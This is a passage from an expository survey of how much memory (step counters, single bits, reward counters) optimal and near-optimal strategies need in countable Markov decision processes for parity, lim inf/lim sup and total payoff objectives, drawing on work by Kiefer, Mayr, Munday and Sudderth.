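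The state now determines the step count, so Markov strategies are no more powerful than memoryless ones. Every Markov strategy wins with probability 0, while one-bit strategies still win with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The answer to Hill's question is therefore no, even when every state has at most two successors.

A single process can show that neither finite memory nor a step counter is enough. Suppose a fair coin toss leads either to the process just described or to the first example of this section, where the controller has to keep returning to s. The value of the combined process is 1. A controller with only finite memory loses in the example with s, and one with only a step counter loses in the other process, so each wins with probability at most 1/2. With a step counter and one bit, the controller can win with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

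### Why one bit is always enough

An ε-optimal Büchi strategy may have to make infinitely many moves that lower the value, so the losses must shrink as the run goes on to keep their total below ε. In an acyclic process, the controller can ensure this by dividing the states into regions by distance from the start and setting a lower limit on the loss in each successive region. But a run that stays in a region long after reaching the goal there may exceed that region's limit. The controller therefore uses one bit to record whether it has seen the goal in the current region, and heads for the next region once it has.

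Kiefer and colleagues use this idea to prove that every acyclic process has a deterministic one-bit strategy that is ε-optimal from any given finite set of starting states. In outline, the proof for one starting state, finite branching and ε = 0.04 has three steps.

1. **Choosing the regions.** Take any strategy σ that wins with probability within 0.02 of the value, however much memory it uses. Let K₁ be the set of states within k₁ steps of the start, with k₁ so large that σ wins without visiting a goal state in K₁ with probability at most 0.005. Since K₁ is finite and the process is acyclic, every run leaves K₁ for good. So there is a larger set L₁, again of all states within some number of steps, such that a run returns to K₁ after that many steps with probability at most 0.005. The next set K₂ is so large that all but 0.0025 of the winning runs visit a goal state in K₂ outside L₁. The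 construction continues in this way, with the allowance halved each time.

2. **A stricter objective.** Let F₁ be the goal states in K₁, and let F_i be the goal states in K_i outside L_(i−1) for larger i. The stricter objective is to visit F₁, F₂, F₃ and so on in turn. On the way from F_i to F_(i+1), the run must stay within K_(i+1) and must not return to K_(i−1). Each allowance counts at most twice, once for missing the goal states and once for returning too far. The total loss is at most 2·(0.005 + 0.0025 + 0.00125 + ⋯) = 0.02, so σ meets the stricter objective with probability within 0.04 of the value.

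3. **Replacing σ by a one-bit strategy.** The part of the run from F_i to F_(i+1) takes place among finitely many states. Give each state in F_(i+1) a reward equal to the highest probability of completing the rest of the stricter objective from there. Some MD strategy maximises the expected reward in this finite process. The one-bit strategy puts these MD strategies together and is optimal for the stricter objective.

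The reward in the third step matters because the controller should not simply maximise its chance of reaching the next goal state. Some goal states may be easy to reach but leave it with a poor chance of reaching later ones.

The bit stores whether the current target's number is odd or even. In a state that belongs to K₅ but not to K₄, for example, the target is F₅ if the run has not visited it yet and F₆ if it has, and the bit distinguishes the two cases. It remains correct if the run goes on beyond K₅ and later comes back for a while. The controller could choose the wrong target only after a return to K₄, but such a run has already failed the stricter objective.

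The result extends to infinite branching, because ladders of states that are not goal states can again replace the infinite choices.

Writing the step count into the state extends the one-bit result from acyclic processes to those with cycles, where the controller uses a step counter and one bit. Following Kiefer and colleagues, the table below shows which kinds of memory always allow ε-optimal strategies for Büchi objectives.

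| Class of process | None (MD) | One bit | Finite memory | Step counter | Step counter and one bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finitely many controlled states | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Acyclic | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| All countable processes | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Kiefer and colleagues point out that the extra bit is not a serious obstacle in computation, for instance when a machine learns the strategy. A program can work with two copies of each state, one for each value of the bit. The infinite state space is a much greater difficulty.

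### Parity objectives: three colours can need the same memory

With the colours 1, 2 and 3, even a strategy that wins with probability 1 may need a step counter and one bit. Kiefer and colleagues recolour the trees to show that the bit is needed. Green states get colour 2 and all other states get colour 1. A red move, which previously lost, now visits a state of colour 3 and then enters the subtree as usual. A run now wins if it visits infinitely many green states and makes only finitely many red moves.

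The one-bit strategy wins with probability 1. The expected total number of red moves is at most 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/10 + ⋯, or about 1.08, so with probability 1 the run contains only finitely many of them. As before, the run visits infinitely many green states.

Memoryless strategies still win with probability 0. If the sum of d_n/n is infinite, the run makes red moves in infinitely many trees with probability 1. If the sum is finite, the run visits green states in only finitely many trees. As before, equalising the path lengths extends the result to Markov strategies.

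Finite memory is not enough either. This follows from the co-Büchi example in the previous section if s has colour 2, t has colour 3 and all other states have colour 1.

### Lévy's zero-one law

To find out how much memory is enough for more colours, Kiefer and colleagues (2020) use *Lévy's zero-one law*, which has already appeared in several proofs above. For a fixed strategy and a set E of runs, let p_i be the probability that the run belongs to E, given its first i steps. The law is that, with probability 1, p_i tends to 1 if the run belongs to E and to 0 if it does not.

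The gambler wins each round with probability 0.6. Let E be the set of runs that end in ruin. From a wealth of i, the probability of ruin is (2/3)^i. If the gambler is never ruined, the wealth tends to infinity and this probability tends to 0. If ruin occurs, the probability is 1 from then on. So the probability of ruin cannot stay near 1/2 forever.

When the objective is shift-invariant and the strategy is memoryless, p_i is the probability of winning from the current state. The law then implies that if the run stays forever in states from which the strategy wins with probability at least 0.1, or any other fixed positive number, it wins with probability 1. It also implies that almost every winning run eventually stays in states where the probability of winning is above 0.99, or any other fixed number below 1.

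### Why more colours seem to need more bits

A run wins a parity objective *through* an even colour e if it visits e infinitely often and higher colours only finitely often. Each winning run wins through exactly one colour. By Lévy's zero-one law, for almost every winning run, the probability of winning through that colour, given the run so far, tends to 1.

This suggests that the controller could follow a near-optimal strategy for a long but fixed number of steps, then commit to the even colour through which it is most likely to win. From then on, it tries to see that colour infinitely often without ever seeing a higher one. This second phase is a Büchi objective in which seeing a higher colour counts as losing, so a step counter and one bit are enough. The controller also uses the step counter to tell when the first phase is over.

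However, the controller has to remember which colour it has chosen. If there are c even colours, this takes log₂ c bits, rounded up. With five even colours, the plan needs three bits for the colour and one for the Büchi objective.

A controller that chooses again whenever another colour looks better can lose. Suppose a corridor of colour 5 connects two rooms, one of colour 2 and one of colour 4. Staying in either room wins, but going back and forth forever loses, because the highest colour seen infinitely often is then 5.

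### Reading the target colour from the state

Kiefer and colleagues prove that the extra bits are unnecessary. They fix the controller's moves in one region for each even colour, so that the current state determines which colour the controller is aiming for.

As in the Büchi proof, it is enough to consider acyclic processes with finite branching. Making two copies of each state encodes the remaining bit in the state, so it remains to find an MD strategy in the enlarged process. Suppose the highest even colour is 4 and ε is 0.06. The construction then has one round for colour 2, one for colour 4 and a final round.

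The objective in the round for colour 2 is to see colour 2 infinitely often and never see a higher colour from now on. By Lévy's law, almost all runs that win through colour 2 reach a state where the probability of meeting this objective is at least 0.9999. All but a small fraction of them do so within some fixed number of steps. With finite branching, only finitely many such states can be reached in that many steps, so the theorem on Büchi objectives gives an MD strategy τ₂ in the enlarged process that meets the objective from each of them with probability at least 0.99.

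The proof now fixes the moves of τ₂ in every state from which τ₂ succeeds with probability at least 0.99. The *core* of this region is the set of states from which τ₂ succeeds with probability at least 0.9999. As in the co-Büchi proof, the gap between the two levels ensures that a run from the core stays in the region forever with probability at least 0.99. By Lévy's law, almost every run that stays there wins through colour 2.

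The round for colour 4 repeats this in the rest of the process, but the run must also avoid the states fixed for colour 2. In the final round, the controller only has to reach one of the two cores from the remaining states. This is a reachability objective, so by Ornstein's theorem an MD strategy comes within 0.01 of the best possible probability.

The rounds for colours 2 and 4 lose at most 0.02 each. The final round loses at most 0.01, and the possibility of leaving a region after reaching its core adds at most another 0.01, so the total loss is at most 0.06. With more colours, the construction needs more rounds and smaller margins but no more memory. Every countable process with a parity objective therefore has a deterministic ε-optimal strategy that uses a step counter and one bit. As with Büchi objectives, a single strategy can cover any finite set of starting states.

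### Optimal parity strategies

The reweighting construction from the section on memoryless strategies reduces the problem of finding optimal strategies to finding strategies that win with probability 1. If one MD strategy in the enlarged process won with probability at least 1/2 from every state, it would win with probability 1 by Lévy's law. But the construction for ε-optimal strategies covers only finitely many starting states at a time, and a run may leave the region where the resulting strategy works well.

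Kiefer and colleagues therefore fix the moves in infinitely many stages. They call this the *sea urchin* construction, after the shape of the part of the process where the moves are fixed. At each stage, this part consists of a finite body around the starting state and finitely many infinite spikes. Inside each spike, the controller follows a strategy from the previous construction. A run that gets deep enough into a spike is likely to stay there forever, and almost every run that stays there wins.

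Each new stage enlarges the body and adds one spike. The moves fixed in the body ensure that at least half of the runs that do not stay in an earlier spike end up staying in the new one and win there. After i stages, the controller therefore wins with probability at least 1 − 1/2^i within the part already fixed, and this bound tends to 1 as i grows. A further step gives a single deterministic strategy that uses a step counter and one bit and is optimal from every state that has an optimal strategy.

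These results complete the classification of parity objectives for countable processes. The next table shows how much memory suffices in every process and is necessary in some, when infinite branching is allowed.

| Objective | ε-optimal strategies | Optimal strategies, if they exist |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | MD | MD |
| Safety | Step counter | MD |
| Büchi (colours 1 and 2) | Step counter and one bit | MD |
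| Co-Büchi (colours 0 and 1) | Step counter | Step counter |
| Colours 0, 1 and 2 | Step counter and one bit | Step counter |
| Colours 1, 2 and 3 | Step counter and one bit | Step counter and one bit |
| Any finite set of colours | Step counter and one bit | Step counter and one bit |

If the process is finitely branching, MD strategies are enough wherever the table lists only a step counter. The entries with an extra bit stay the same.

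## Rewards judged one at a time: lim inf, lim sup and expected payoff

Some goals depend on how large the individual rewards are in the long run rather than on their sums or averages. To keep the lim inf of the rewards at 0 or above, the controller needs the same memory as for co-Büchi objectives, which is none under finite branching and a step counter otherwise. For the lim sup, ε-optimal strategies need a step counter and one bit, as for Büchi objectives. Optimal strategies need no memory for Büchi objectives, but for the lim sup with real-valued rewards they may need a step counter or randomisation.

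### Infinitely many co-Büchi conditions

The point payoff objective, which requires the rewards to have a lim inf of at least 0, is a co-Büchi objective when all rewards are integers. Conversely, any co-Büchi objective becomes a point payoff objective if transitions into bad states have reward −1 and all others have reward 0. In a finite process, the equivalence also holds for real rewards, because there is a largest negative reward, say −0.01, and a run with infinitely many negative rewards has a lim inf of at most −0.01.

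In an infinite process, negative rewards can come arbitrarily close to 0. Suppose that on rung i of a ladder the controller can stay or climb to rung i+1, and that both moves have reward −1/i. The controller wins by climbing forever, because the rewards tend to 0, but loses if it stays forever on any rung i, because the lim inf is then −1/i.

In general, the lim inf is at least 0 if and only if, for every i, the run has only finitely many rewards below −1/2^i. The condition for each i is a co-Büchi objective, so a winning run meets infinitely many co-Büchi objectives at once.

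### From conditions to deadlines

Mayr and Munday turn the infinitely many conditions into a single safety condition by setting a deadline for each. Let σ be any strategy, however much memory it uses, that wins with probability at least the value minus ε. On every winning run, the rewards below −1/2 eventually stop. So there is a deadline n₁ such that the probability that σ wins but still receives a reward below −1/2 after step n₁ is at most ε/2. Similarly, there is a deadline n₂ for the rewards below −1/4 that σ misses on winning runs with probability at most ε/4, and in general the i-th deadline n_i is missed on winning runs with probability at most ε/2^i. These bounds sum to ε, so σ meets every deadline with probability at least the value minus 2ε.

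For example, let ε be 0.01, and suppose that for each i the probability of a reward below −1/2^i after step n is at most 0.9^n. The allowed losses are 0.005, 0.0025, 0.00125 and so on, and steps 51, 57 and 64 are late enough to be the deadlines for the first three.

Meeting all the deadlines is a safety condition, because a single transition can violate it. With the deadlines above, a reward of −0.3 at step 60 violates the condition for −1/4, whatever happens later. Every run that meets all the deadlines satisfies the point payoff objective, so it is enough to find a simple strategy for this stricter condition.

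Whether a transition is forbidden depends on when the run takes it, but each state of S(M) includes the step count. A transition with reward −0.3 can therefore be allowed from (s, 40) and forbidden from (s, 60). Since S(M) is acyclic, the safety lemma from the section on the step counter gives an MD strategy that loses at most another ε. The total loss is at most 3ε, and ε can be arbitrarily small, so in every countable process some deterministic strategy with a step counter is ε-optimal for point payoffs.

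Finite memory is not enough with infinite branching. The co-Büchi example with states s and t shows this if entering t has reward −1, leaving it has reward +1 and all other transitions have reward 0. Adding a reward counter doesn't help, because the total reward is 0 whenever the run is in s.

### Distance in place of a clock

In a finitely branching process, the controller does not need the step counter. The proof by Mayr and Munday replaces the number of steps with the *distance* of a state, the length of the shortest path to it from the start. Only finitely many states lie within any given distance. A run in a state at distance *n* has taken at least *n* steps, and possibly many more.

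Suppose again that the rewards below −1/4 must stop by step 57. If a transition with reward −0.3 leaves a state at distance 58 or more, every run that takes it misses this deadline. For every deadline, the proof redirects all such transitions to a dead end with reward −1 forever. Runs that meet the deadlines never take these transitions, so σ still wins with probability at least the value minus 2ε.

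Transitions near the start are unchanged, even though a run may take them long after a deadline. For instance, a loop with reward −0.3 at distance 3 is still available at step 1,000. It does harm only if the run takes it infinitely often, which Transience rules out. A run that visits no state infinitely often eventually leaves every finite set of states for good. From some point on, its distance stays above n₁ and it has no reward below −1/2. From some later point on, its distance stays above n₂ and it has no reward below −1/4. The same holds for each later bound, so the run wins.

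For the converse, the proof has to show that a run loses if it keeps returning to some state. This is false if the controller can repeat a loop without negative rewards. Mayr and Munday therefore treat separately the states from which the controller can avoid negative rewards forever with certainty. An MD strategy for safety wins from these states, so Mayr and Munday replace them with an endless chain with reward 0, and a run that enters the chain counts as transient.

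Now let s be any state that remains, other than the dead end. The argument has three steps:

1. **A negative reward is never far away.** There are numbers k and δ > 0 such that, under every strategy, a run that visits s has a negative reward within the next k steps with probability at least δ. Otherwise the controller could avoid negative rewards from s for any given number of steps. As s has finitely many successors, it could always move to one from which this is still true, and so avoid negative rewards forever. But then s would be one of the states set aside.
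2. **The negative reward is not too close to 0.** Only finitely many transitions are reachable within k steps, so the negative rewards among them have a largest member, such as −0.001.
3. **Returning forever loses.** A run that visits s infinitely often faces this chance infinitely often. With probability 1, it has a reward of −0.001 or less infinitely often, so its lim inf is negative.

In the changed process, every strategy therefore wins the point payoff objective with the same probability as it achieves Transience. The theorem on Transience gives an MD strategy that loses at most another ε. Combined with the safety moves in the states set aside, this strategy wins in the original process with probability at least the value minus 3ε.

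Steps 1 and 2 both need finite branching. In the example with s and t, the controller can make the risk on each visit arbitrarily small, so no fixed δ exists. If a state has infinitely many successors, the negative rewards one step away may be −1/2, −1/3, −1/4 and so on, with no largest member.

Mayr and Munday reverse the reduction to show that the use of Transience is unavoidable. In a finitely branching process, they give every transition out of a state at distance d the reward −1/(d+1). On a transient run the rewards tend to 0, so the run wins. A run that keeps returning to a state at distance 9 receives the reward −0.1 infinitely often, so it loses. Any proof that MD strategies suffice for point payoffs therefore also proves that they suffice for Transience under finite branching. With infinite branching, Transience still needs no memory, but point payoffs can require it. Mayr and Munday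 prove that MD strategies still suffice for point payoffs if the process is universally transient.

Optimal strategies, where they exist, need no more memory than ε-optimal ones. This follows from reweighting and Lévy's law, as for the earlier objectives. Under infinite branching, the same argument applied to S(M) gives an optimal strategy with a step counter.

### The lim sup: aiming higher each time

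The lim sup of the rewards is at least 0 if, for every i, rewards of at least −1/2^i occur infinitely often. With integer rewards, this means that rewards of at least 0 occur infinitely often, which is a Büchi objective. The lower bounds for Büchi objectives therefore also apply here, and neither finite memory nor a step counter is enough for ε-optimal strategies.

For the lim sup, a step counter and one bit are still enough when rewards are real numbers. Mayr and Munday prove this by reducing the problem to an ordinary Büchi objective. They put the step count into the state and replace each infinite choice with a ladder whose rungs have reward −1, so a strategy that climbs forever loses. The memory requirement is therefore the same for finite and infinite branching.

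The proof then sets a minimum reward that rises with distance. Up to some distance n₁, a transition counts as good if its reward is at least −1/2. Between n₁ and n₂ the reward must be at least −1/4, between n₂ and n₃ at least −1/8, and so on. If the zones are wide enough, all of a near-optimal strategy's winning runs contain a good transition in every zone, except for a set of runs with probability at most ε. Each zone is finite, so in an acyclic process a run eventually leaves it and never returns. A run with infinitely many good transitions therefore has some in zones arbitrarily far out, where the minimum is arbitrarily close to 0, so it wins. The controller only has to take good transitions infinitely often, and one bit of memory is enough for that in an acyclic process.

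Real rewards can increase the memory that optimal strategies need. In an example by Mayr and Munday, the controller repeatedly starts at the bottom of a ladder and climbs, with reward −1 for each move up. From rung i it can return to the bottom with reward −1/i. There are no random states. The controller wins with certainty by returning from rung 1, then from rung 2, then from rung 3 and so on, because the return rewards −1, −1/2, −1/3, … have lim sup 0 and the climbing rewards do not change this.

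A deterministic controller with finite memory always loses. Its memory mode when it leaves the bottom determines whether it climbs forever or returns, and from which rung. If it has three modes and returns from rungs 5, 20 and 100, the lim sup is at most −0.01. With integer rewards this problem cannot arise, because the controller can return from the same rung forever and receive a reward of 0 each time.

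A step counter solves the problem. If the controller goes to rung i on its i-th trip, that trip takes i+1 steps, so it returns after 1, 4, 8, 13, … steps and climbs at all other times. A controller without memory can also win by tossing a coin on every rung and returning if it lands heads. Each trip then has a positive chance of going beyond any given rung, so with probability 1 infinitely many trips go beyond it.

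Mayr and Munday prove that both solutions work in general: if an optimal strategy for the lim sup exists, there is also a deterministic one with a step counter and a randomised one without memory. For the step counter, they again divide an acyclic process into finite zones around the start. If the controller can win from every state with probability 1, it can also reach a reward of at least −1/2^i beyond any given zone with probability 1. By Ornstein's theorem, some MD strategy does so with probability at least 3/4. If the i-th zone is wide enough, this strategy succeeds before the run leaves that zone with probability at least 1/2. The proof fixes these moves zone by zone. Every run passes through all the zones and has a chance of at least 1/2 of succeeding in each, so with probability 1 it succeeds in infinitely many. Reweighting extends this to optimal strategies that win with probability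 below 1.

The bit is unnecessary here because a controller that has already found a good reward in the current zone can keep looking for another without lowering its chance of winning.

The following table gives the classification for both kinds of threshold.

| Objective | ε-optimal strategies | Optimal strategies, if they exist |
|---|---|---|
| Lim inf at least 0, finite branching | MD | MD |
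| Lim inf at least 0, infinite branching | Step counter | Step counter |
| Lim sup at least 0, integer rewards | Step counter and one bit | MD |
| Lim sup at least 0, real rewards | Step counter and one bit | Step counter, or memoryless randomised |

If the lim sup has to be strictly above 0, ε-optimal strategies need the same memory. For a large enough k, nearly all runs with a positive lim sup have a lim sup of at least 1/2^k, so the controller can aim for that threshold instead. Mayr and Munday leave open how much memory optimal strategies need for the strict version.

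### Probability and expectation

A controller may also want to maximise the expected lim inf or lim sup, which can lead to the opposite choice. Suppose it chooses once between a safe option, which gives a reward of 1 at every step, and a gamble, which gives 100 at every step with probability 0.1 and −1 at every step with probability 0.9. The safe option keeps the rewards at 0 or above with probability 1, and the gamble does so with probability 0.1. But the expected lim inf is 1 for the safe option and 0.1 · 100 − 0.9 · 1 = 9.1 for the gamble. Each option's expected lim sup equals its expected lim inf, since the rewards on each run are constant.

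The expected lim sup also differs from the lim sup of the expected rewards. In an example from Mayr and Munday, a coin toss chooses between the reward sequences 0, 1, 0, 1, … and 1, 0, 1, 0, …. Both have lim sup 1, so the expected lim sup is 1. But the expected reward at each step is 1/2, so the lim sup of the expected rewards is 1/2. The expected lim inf is 0, while the lim inf of the expected rewards is 1/2. Flesch, Predtetchinski and Sudderth (2018), in *Simplifying optimal strategies in limsup and liminf stochastic games*, draw the same distinction and describe the lim sup as a measure of peak performance.

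An MDP can have an optimal strategy for the threshold objective but none for the expected payoff. One example is a ladder where climbing gives reward 0 and stepping off at rung i gives reward 1 − 1/i forever. Every strategy keeps the lim inf at 0 or above, so every strategy is optimal for the threshold 0. The expected lim inf can be made arbitrarily close to 1, but no strategy reaches 1.

### When a strategy attains the best expectation

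When an optimal strategy for the expected payoff exists, finding a simple one reduces to a threshold problem. Let the rewards be bounded and attached to the states, and let the value of a state now be the supremum of the expected lim sup over all strategies from that state. No strategy can increase the value of the current state on average, so this value converges with probability 1. The expected lim sup, given the run so far, never exceeds the value of the current state, and by Lévy's theorem it converges to the actual lim sup. The lim sup of the rewards is therefore at most the limit of the values.

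A strategy is optimal exactly if it loses nothing in either of two places:

- It never makes a move that lowers the value. Gambling theorists call such a strategy *thrifty*.
- With probability 1, the reward of the current state comes within any given margin of its value infinitely often. Such a strategy is *equalizing*.

For the lim inf, an equalizing strategy must eventually keep the reward within any given margin of the value.

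Suppose a coin toss leads either to a part of the process where every state has value 6 or to a part where every state has value 2. The starting value is 4. Under an optimal strategy, the rewards must keep coming close to 6 in the first part and to 2 in the second. So we can subtract each state's value from its reward, which turns 5.9 into −0.1 in the first part and 2 into 0 in the second. If we keep only the moves that some optimal strategy uses, no move lowers the value. A strategy is then optimal for the expected lim sup exactly if the lim sup of the new rewards is at least 0 with probability 1.

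Mayr and Munday use this reduction, which follows earlier work by Sudderth, to carry over the upper bounds for optimal threshold strategies. The subtraction usually produces fractions even if the original rewards are integers, so the results for real rewards apply here.

### Good Markov strategies and Sudderth's two questions

Work on expected payoffs began with near-optimal strategies. Hill and Pestien proved in *The existence of good Markov strategies for decision processes with general payoffs* (1987) that randomised Markov strategies do as well as general ones for a broad class of payoffs. Deterministic Markov strategies suffice under additional boundedness and convexity assumptions. The class includes product rewards as well as the lim inf rewards mentioned earlier. Mayr and Munday note in *Strategy Complexity of Mean Payoff, Total Payoff and Point Payoff Objectives* (2021) that Hill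 and Pestien's results also cover the lim sup of the expected average reward.

The expected lim sup of the rewards does not belong to this class. If all rewards are 0 or 1, it equals the probability of getting reward 1 infinitely often. For this objective, the chain of trees from the previous section has value 1, but every Markov strategy attains 0.

For optimal strategies, the step counter is enough even for the lim sup. Sudderth (2020), in *Optimal markov strategies*, proved that if every state has an optimal strategy for the expected lim sup, then every state also has an optimal Markov strategy. For the expected lim inf, Sudderth proved this only when the state space is finite. Even then, finite memory may not be enough. In the co-Büchi example, which has only the states s and t in the gambling format, an optimal strategy has an expected lim inf of 0, while every finite-memory strategy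 gets −1. For the lim sup, Flesch and colleagues credit Dubins and Savage with proving that a process with a finite state space has a memoryless optimal strategy whenever it has an optimal one.

Sudderth left two questions open, and Mayr and Munday answered yes to both:

- **Does the result for the expected lim inf extend to countably many states?** It does, because optimal strategies for the lim inf threshold need only a step counter. Under finite branching, an MD strategy is enough.
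- **If every state has an optimal strategy for the expected lim sup, is there also an optimal memoryless one, possibly randomised?** There is, because memoryless randomised strategies suffice for the lim sup threshold. Randomisation is necessary, since on the ladder with returns the best expected lim sup is 0 and every deterministic finite-memory strategy stays below it.

Whether memoryless strategies suffice depends on the axioms of probability. Mayr and Munday build their strategy by mixing infinitely many MD strategies, and their proof uses countable additivity, the standard rule that the probabilities of countably many disjoint events add up. Dubins and Savage found a counterexample in a weaker theory that requires this only for finitely many events.

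Mayr and Munday describe the memory needed for ε-optimal expected payoffs as an open question. Processes with rewards of 0 and 1 give lower bounds on this memory. For the expected lim sup, neither a step counter alone nor finite memory alone is enough, and it is open whether a step counter and one bit always suffice. For the expected lim inf, Hill and Pestien's theorem provides good Markov strategies. The open question there is about finitely branching processes, where MD strategies are enough if all rewards are 0 or 1.

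## The reward counter: keeping the running total from staying below zero

For the total payoff objective, the controller has to know the sum of its rewards so far. A reward counter is enough if the process is finitely branching, and otherwise the controller may need a step counter as well. A step counter cannot replace the reward counter, because in some processes with value 1, every strategy with just a step counter and finite memory wins with probability 0.

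### Why the total matters

A run wins the total payoff objective if the lim inf of its running sums is at least 0. With integer rewards, this means the total is negative only finitely often. With real rewards, the total can stay below 0 forever as long as it tends to 0. For example, a run with rewards −1, 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20, … wins because its totals are −1, −1/2, −1/3, −1/4, −1/5, ….

An early loss stays in the running total, so the objective is not shift-invariant, and the best move in a state may depend on the history that led there.

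This can happen even in a finite process. Suppose a run starts with fair coin tosses. Each head adds 1 to the total, and the first tail leads to a controlled state c, where the controller can try or stop. Trying subtracts 1 from the total, then leads to a haven with probability 1/2 and back to c otherwise. Stopping leaves the total unchanged, but it leads to the haven with probability only 1/4 and to a dead end otherwise. Every reward is 0 in the haven and −1 in the dead end.

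The controller should try while its total is at least 1 and stop when it is 0, because another try would leave the total negative for good. This strategy wins with probability 1/2. Without memory, the best strategy is to try every time, which wins with probability 1/3. Randomising between the two moves gives a lower probability.

No controller with finite memory can carry out the optimal strategy, because the number of heads is unbounded and the controller has to allow exactly that many tries. A step counter is not enough either. If each toss takes one step and each try takes two, a run that is in c after four steps may have had three heads, for a total of 3, or one head and a failed try, for a total of 0. But finite memory can come very close to the optimum here. A controller that counts up to 10 departs from the optimal strategy only after more than ten heads, which has probability 1/2,048.

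In an infinite process, finite memory may not even come close.

### Storing the total in the state

The upper bounds use the process R(M) from the first section, whose states (s, r) include the running total r. The total payoff of M is the point payoff of R(M).

If M is finitely branching, so is R(M), since (s, r) has as many successors as s. The theorem on point payoffs then gives an ε-optimal MD strategy for R(M), which the controller can copy in M by keeping a reward counter. Mayr and Munday conclude that deterministic strategies with a reward counter are enough for ε-optimal play in every finitely branching process. The counter has to hold numbers of the same type as the rewards, so real rewards need a real-valued counter.

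The same holds for optimal strategies, where they exist. The reweighting argument for these requires a shift-invariant objective, and the point payoff in R(M) is shift-invariant even though the total payoff in M is not. If a run of M starts with the reward −1 and then has only zeros, the matching run of R(M) has the rewards −1, −1, −1, …. Removing the first reward from the run of R(M) doesn't affect the objective, because the later states still record the deficit.

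With infinite branching, strategies for point payoffs may need a step counter in R(M), and translating them back to M also requires a reward counter. The co-Büchi example with states s and t from the previous section shows that the reward counter alone is not enough. Entering t has reward −1 and leaving it has reward +1, so the total is −1 in t and 0 in s, and a run wins exactly if it visits t finitely often. Since the reward counter is always 0 in s, every strategy with a reward counter and finite memory wins with probability 0, although a step counter is enough to win with probability 1.

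### A gadget that the controller has to copy

*Forcing infinite memory for lim inf total payoff objectives in countable MDPs* (Munday, 2021) gives an example MDP that shows why a step counter cannot replace the reward counter. In this MDP, which has integer rewards and finite branching, the states already determine the step count, but ε-optimal strategies still need infinite memory.

In the version by Mayr and Munday, the process is a chain of gadgets. In gadget n, a random branch i from 0 to k(n) adds i · m_n to the total. All branches lead to the same controlled state, where the controller picks an option j from 0 to k(n), which subtracts j · m_n. Option j also has a risk ε_j(n) of leading to a trap, where every reward is −1 and the run is lost. This risk decreases as j increases and is zero when j = k(n).

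The controller has to balance two dangers:

- If j is larger than i, the controller *overspends*, and the total becomes negative.
- If j is smaller than i, the total stays positive, but the controller has taken a larger risk than necessary.

The best choice is to copy chance by picking j = i, which returns the total to its level before the gadget.

The numbers m_n grow so fast that a surplus from earlier gadgets can never offset a net loss in a later one. The first is 1, and every later m_n is 2k(n) times the sum of all the earlier ones. If k(n) = 2 throughout, the first five are 1, 4, 20, 100 and 500. The first three gadgets can then add at most 2 · (1 + 4 + 20) = 50 to the total. If the controller takes a net loss of one unit in the fourth gadget, which is 100, the total falls to −50 or lower.

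The controller can recover from overspending once by making up the deficit in a later gadget. But if it overspends in infinitely many gadgets, the total keeps falling below −1 and the run is lost.

### What happens when the controller confuses two branches

The probabilities have to make copying safe in the long run and any other behaviour fatal. The case k(n) = 2 shows how this works. With natural logarithms, the branches 0 and 1 have the probabilities

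δ_0(n) = 1/log n and δ_1(n) = 1/log log n

and branch 2 has the remaining probability. The risks are

ε_0(n) = 1/(n log n) and ε_1(n) = 1/(n log n log log n)

and option 2 has no risk. In gadget 1,000,000, the three branches have probabilities of about 0.07, 0.38 and 0.55. Option 0 leads to the trap about 7 times in a hundred million, and option 1 about 3 times.

A controller that always copies falls into the trap in gadget n with probability δ_0ε_0 + δ_1ε_1. Another controller might recognise branch 2 but be unable to tell branches 0 and 1 apart. If it picks option 0 after both, it takes the larger risk ε_0 after branch 1, which contributes δ_1ε_0 to the probability of falling into the trap. If it picks option 1 after both, it gives up more reward than it received whenever branch 0 occurs, which has probability δ_0.

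| After branches 0 and 1, the controller picks | Probability of the relevant error in gadget n | Sum over all gadgets |
|---|---|---|
| The matching option | 1/(n log² n) + 1/(n log n (log log n)²) | Finite |
| Always option 0 | 1/(n log n log log n) | Infinite |
| Always option 1 | 1/log n | Infinite |

The derivative of −1/log x is 1/(x log² x), so comparison with an integral shows that the terms 1/(n log² n) from gadget N onwards have a finite sum of about 1/log N. Similarly, the terms 1/(n log n (log log n)²) sum to about 1/log log N. If the chain starts at gadget 1,000,000, these sums are about 0.07 and 0.38, so a controller that copies avoids the trap forever with probability about 0.64.

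For a controller that always picks option 0, the relevant function is log log log x, which has derivative 1/(x log x log log x) and tends to infinity extremely slowly. The extra risks sum to only about 0.73 between gadget 10^6 and gadget 10^100, but their sum over all gadgets is infinite, so the controller is certain to end in the trap. A controller that always picks option 1 fails much sooner. It overspends about once in every 14 gadgets near gadget 10^6, and the sum of 1/log n is infinite because each term is larger than 1/n.

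Randomising does not help. If the controller picks option 1 with probability α and option 0 otherwise, the probability of one of these two errors is

α · δ_0 + (1 − α) · δ_1ε_0

This is a weighted average of the two probabilities, so it is at least the smaller one, δ_1ε_0, whatever α is. The sum is therefore still infinite, even if the controller changes α from gadget to gadget. Option 2 is worse than either, because it overspends after both branches.

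### Adding branches slowly

With three branches, three memory modes are enough to copy. To defeat every finite memory, the number of branches has to grow without bound. The general definitions extend the pattern above. For each i below k(n),

- δ_i(n) is 1 divided by the logarithm taken i + 1 times, so that δ_2(n) = 1/log log log n
- ε_i(n) is 1/(n · log n · log log n ⋯), with i + 1 logarithmic factors.

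The top branch, k(n), has the remaining probability, and its option has no risk.

Suppose the controller confuses two branches i < j below the top one. As before, its probability of error is at least δ_jε_i. Since the δ's increase with the branch number, this is at least δ_(i+1)ε_i = ε_(i+1). The ε's decrease with the branch number, so if the controller confuses any two branches below the top, its probability of error is at least ε_(k(n)−1)(n).

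This cost falls each time the process adds a branch. If k(n) grew too fast, the sum of the costs could become finite, and a controller that confuses branches might survive. Mayr and Munday therefore let k(n) rise from a to a + 1 only when n is large enough to meet three conditions:

1. Since the last increase, the values of ε_(a−1)(n) have summed to at least 1. Each stage then adds at least 1 to the total cost of confusion, so this cost is infinite.
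2. From this gadget onwards, the cost of copying branch a sums to at most 1/2^(a+1). Over all branches, the cost of copying is then at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ⋯ = 1.
3. The probabilities δ_0, δ_1, …, δ_a sum to less than 1, so there is some probability left for the top branch.

The function k(n) therefore grows very slowly. It reaches 2 at about n = 5 · 10^23, when 1/log log n falls to 1/4. It reaches 3 only when 1/log log log n falls to 1/8, and by then n has about 10^1,294 digits. A controller with one bit of memory is bound to confuse two branches below the top only from this point on. The lower bound concerns infinite runs, and such a controller can do well for an extremely long time.

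### Why every finite memory fails
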